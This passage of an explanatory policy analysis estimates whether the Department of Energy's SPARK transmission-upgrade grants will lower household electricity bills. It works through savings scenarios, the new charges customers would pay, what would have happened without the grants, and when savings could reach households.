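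The larger problem is that SPARK adds transfer capacity rather than generating capacity. In DOE's release, Assistant Secretary Catherine Jereza called it "grid capacity", which is more accurate than the "electricity capacity" used elsewhere in it. If SPARK were adding 23 GW of power plants, that would be about 44 times the roughly 525 MW of new generating capacity that PJM's July auction attracted, and it would do far more to lower prices.

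The total may be too high even as a measure of transfer capacity, because gains on lines along the same route can't be added together. DOE hasn't said whether it adjusted for this, or what weather it assumed for lines with dynamic ratings.

### How much the upgrades must save to break even

The $1.9 billion in grants equals $19 for each of the 100 million people, or $47.50 for a household of 2.5. At EIA's expected price for 2026, a household using 860 kilowatt-hours a month will pay about $1,880 for the year. If DOE had given the money directly to these households, the one-time payment would have covered about nine days of electricity.

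Customers would pay toward the recipients' share every year. If all of it enters electricity rates, the charge will be about $400 million in the first full year, or $4 per person and $10 per household. The upgrades must save customers more than that for their costs to fall overall.

Households use only about 40 percent of US electricity, and businesses and public bodies use the rest, so households won't pay all of the charge or receive all of the savings. A 40 percent share of the charge would be $160 million, or $4 per household. If households also receive 40 percent of the savings, the upgrades would still have to save $400 million in total for households to break even.

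Those shares could differ, especially where regulators divide transmission costs by peak demand. If households paid half of the $400 million but received 40 percent of the savings, the upgrades would have to save more than $500 million a year for households to save money overall.

### Three estimates of the savings

The estimates below assume that all the projects are in service, that 100 million people live in 40 million households, and that customers receive the full savings.

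- **Low: $235 million a year.** American Electric Power's new wires in southern Texas save about $15 million a year on 240 miles of line. At the same rate, SPARK's 1,500 miles would save $94 million. Gridraven's estimate for dynamic ratings in PJM is worth about $6,700 a year for each of the region's roughly 88,000 miles of line. At that rate, 21,000 miles of grid-enhancing technologies would save about $140 million.
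- **Middle: $530 million a year.** About 29 percent of Americans are in the group of 100 million. If congestion costs are spread by population, the group's areas account for about $3.5 billion of the $12 billion national total for 2024. This estimate assumes that SPARK eliminates 15 percent of that amount, a little less than the share Gridraven expects dynamic ratings to save in PJM.
- **High: $2.1 billion a year.** This estimate assumes that SPARK relieves 60 percent of congestion throughout the areas it serves, the most that Oncor expected from 5 percent more capacity.

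| Estimate | Total savings | Savings per household | New charge per household | Net effect on a household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $235 million | $2 a year | $4 a year | Pays $2 more |
| Middle | $530 million | $5 a year | $4 a year | Pays $1 less |
| High | $2.1 billion | $21 a year | $4 a year | Pays $17 less |

The low estimate may understate the savings, because it is calculated as if SPARK's lines were typical, and recipients had good reason to choose congested ones. The high estimate is very unlikely, because SPARK covers about 4 percent of the roughly 600,000 miles of US transmission lines. Relieving congestion on those lines would also shift some of it to others.

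The Department of Energy's ten-year payback target is a check on the middle estimate. If every project met it, $5.25 billion of work would save about $525 million a year. But applicants didn't all have to meet it, and the target excludes interest. At 7 percent interest, the same savings would take nearly 18 years to cover the cost.

The 23 GW of extra capacity provides another way to check the savings estimate. Most congestion costs occur in about 5 percent of hours, or 438 hours a year. If the upgrades carried an extra 23 GW in all those hours, and each megawatt-hour cost $50 less than the local power it replaced, the upgrades would save about $500 million a year. If only half the capacity were useful, they would save about $250 million, close to the low estimate. The $50 difference is an assumption, and real differences vary widely by place and hour.

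The cost to customers is also uncertain. If the recipients' spending beyond an even split with DOE stays out of rates, the first-year charge will be about $230 million instead of $400 million, and customers would roughly break even under the low estimate. The charge would also fall by about a third by the 21st year. An upgrade that costs customers money at first could therefore save them money later, if it still relieves congestion.

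Other benefits, such as lower capacity costs, could add to these amounts. If the upgrades let areas with expensive capacity replace 1,000 MW of it with capacity costing $100 less per MW per day, customers would save about $37 million a year. This benefit may be small for now in PJM, where capacity is scarce throughout the region.

Savings would also be larger in a year with high fuel prices and severe weather, such as 2022, when congestion cost $21 billion nationwide. In a year like that, an average household would be about $33 better off under the high estimate and about $5 better off under the middle estimate.

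### How this compares with household bills

Even at the high estimate, the saving would be less than 1 percent of a $1,880 yearly bill. EIA's price forecasts imply that a household with that bill will pay about $103 more in 2026 than in 2025, and a further $52 in 2027. A saving of $1 to $17 would offset about 2 to 33 percent of the 2027 increase.

Relieving congestion could not plausibly lower bills by 5 percent for 100 million people. Each household would have to save about $94 a year after paying the new charges. If households received 40 percent of the total savings, that total would have to be nearly $10 billion a year, almost three times the estimated $3.5 billion in congestion costs for these areas.

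Some households could still save much more than the average. If the middle estimate's savings went to only eight million households near the most congested lines, each would save about $26 a year before new charges. The other 32 million would save nothing and might pay slightly more. The effect on local bills will depend on which lines the recipients upgrade and how regulators share the costs, so a national average can't be used to predict bills in Allentown or Dayton.

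Households may also benefit indirectly if businesses pass on their savings through lower prices. If businesses passed on everything, an average household would gain about $42 a year after charges under the high estimate. Competition would probably force some businesses to lower their prices, but others would keep the savings as profit.

### What would have happened without the grants?

Wright doesn't know which projects would have gone ahead without federal money, but the applications may contain some evidence. DOE asked applicants why they needed its funding rather than money from elsewhere. Applicants had an obvious reason to say they needed it, and DOE hasn't published their answers.

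DOE scored applications partly on their "near-term impact", which favors projects with finished designs and few permits left to obtain. Utilities were often already close to starting such projects, so some grants will probably speed up work that would have happened anyway.

The table shows how the answer changes SPARK's effect on all customers, including businesses, in the first full year.

| Estimate | If no project would have gone ahead | If every project would have gone ahead |
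|---|---|---|
| Low | Customers pay $165 million more | Customers pay nearly $230 million less |
| Middle | Customers pay $130 million less | Customers pay nearly $230 million less |
| High | Customers pay $1.7 billion less | Customers pay nearly $230 million less |

If utilities would have done all the work anyway, customers would have received the savings without SPARK. But they would also have had to pay for the full $5.25 billion, with a first-year charge of about $630 million instead of $400 million. The grants would lower that charge by having taxpayers pay part of it, saving each household a little over $2 a year, but they wouldn't make the power system cheaper to run.

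SPARK's effect is probably somewhere between these extremes. If the grants brought every project forward by three years, SPARK could be credited with three years of savings, or about $1.6 billion under the middle estimate, and with the lower charges afterward. Customers would also start paying for the work three years sooner.

DOE would also overstate SPARK's effect if it measured gains against the old fixed line limits instead of the temperature-adjusted ones that grid operators are adopting anyway.

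### Lower bills or smaller increases?

DOE's claim could be true even if everyone's bill goes up. Under the high estimate, a household that would have paid $1,930 in 2027 without SPARK would pay $1,913 if all the upgrades were already in service. That is $17 less than without SPARK, but still $33 more than in 2026. DOE hasn't specified whether "lower" means lower than today or lower than without the upgrades.

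Gas prices and demand also affect costs, so isolating SPARK's effect requires estimating what costs would have been without the upgrades. Researchers could, for example, recalculate wholesale prices with the old line limits, much as Monitoring Analytics recalculates PJM's auctions without data centers.

Some of the necessary data should exist. Applicants had to give each line's transfer capacity before the upgrade and the capacity they projected afterward, in megawatts. DOE plans to collect results from the projects and use them to measure the program's benefits. An evaluation would be more useful to households if it also tracked who received the savings and how much utilities added to rates.

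### When could savings reach households?

DOE expects the projects to come online in "record time" (Howland, 2026, *Advanced transmission projects get $1.9B in DOE funding*). The schedule has already slipped slightly, as DOE had planned to notify the selected applicants in August but announced its choices in late September.

Wright's hope for some gains before this winter looks too optimistic. By early December, DOE had reported no signed awards, and FirstEnergy doesn't expect to start its trial until early 2027. Crews can install sensors quickly, and a recipient could start work before signing an award if it accepted the risk of not being repaid. But operators need to connect the sensors to their software and check that the new limits are reliable. A few lines might benefit before spring, but that would fall far short of lowering costs for 100 million people.

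The quickest sensor projects could be working by late 2027. New wires will take longer. If crews start in early 2027 and need 18 to 36 months, the lines will be ready between mid-2028 and early 2030. SPARK's rules allow work to continue as late as January 2031, and a new long-distance line such as the Three Corners Connector may need most of that time.

Costs could rise slightly before they fall. Crews usually have to switch off a line to replace its wires, which can congest nearby lines. They can limit the congestion by working in spring and autumn, when demand is low, but this can make the work take longer.

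Once an upgrade is in service, its savings still have to reach households through utilities' fuel charges or households' supply contracts. This takes longest in places like New Jersey, where utilities buy power on overlapping three-year contracts. If a new line entered service in January 2030 and suppliers lowered their bids at the next auction, a third of a household's supply would become cheaper in June 2030, another third in June 2031 and the rest in June 2032. Suppliers might lower their bids earlier if they were confident that the line would open on time. But the utility that owns the line could start charging for it in 2030, so some households could pay the full cost for two years before receiving the full savings.

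Interruptions to federal funding could cause further delays. Latitude Media's *DOE sends a list of retained projects to Congress* reports that 13 projects from the program's earlier rounds appeared on DOE's list of canceled awards in October 2025 and then on a later list of awards it was keeping. DOE had apparently reinstated them. A similar interruption to SPARK could leave a utility waiting months to learn whether it would receive its grant, which would also delay any savings for its customers.
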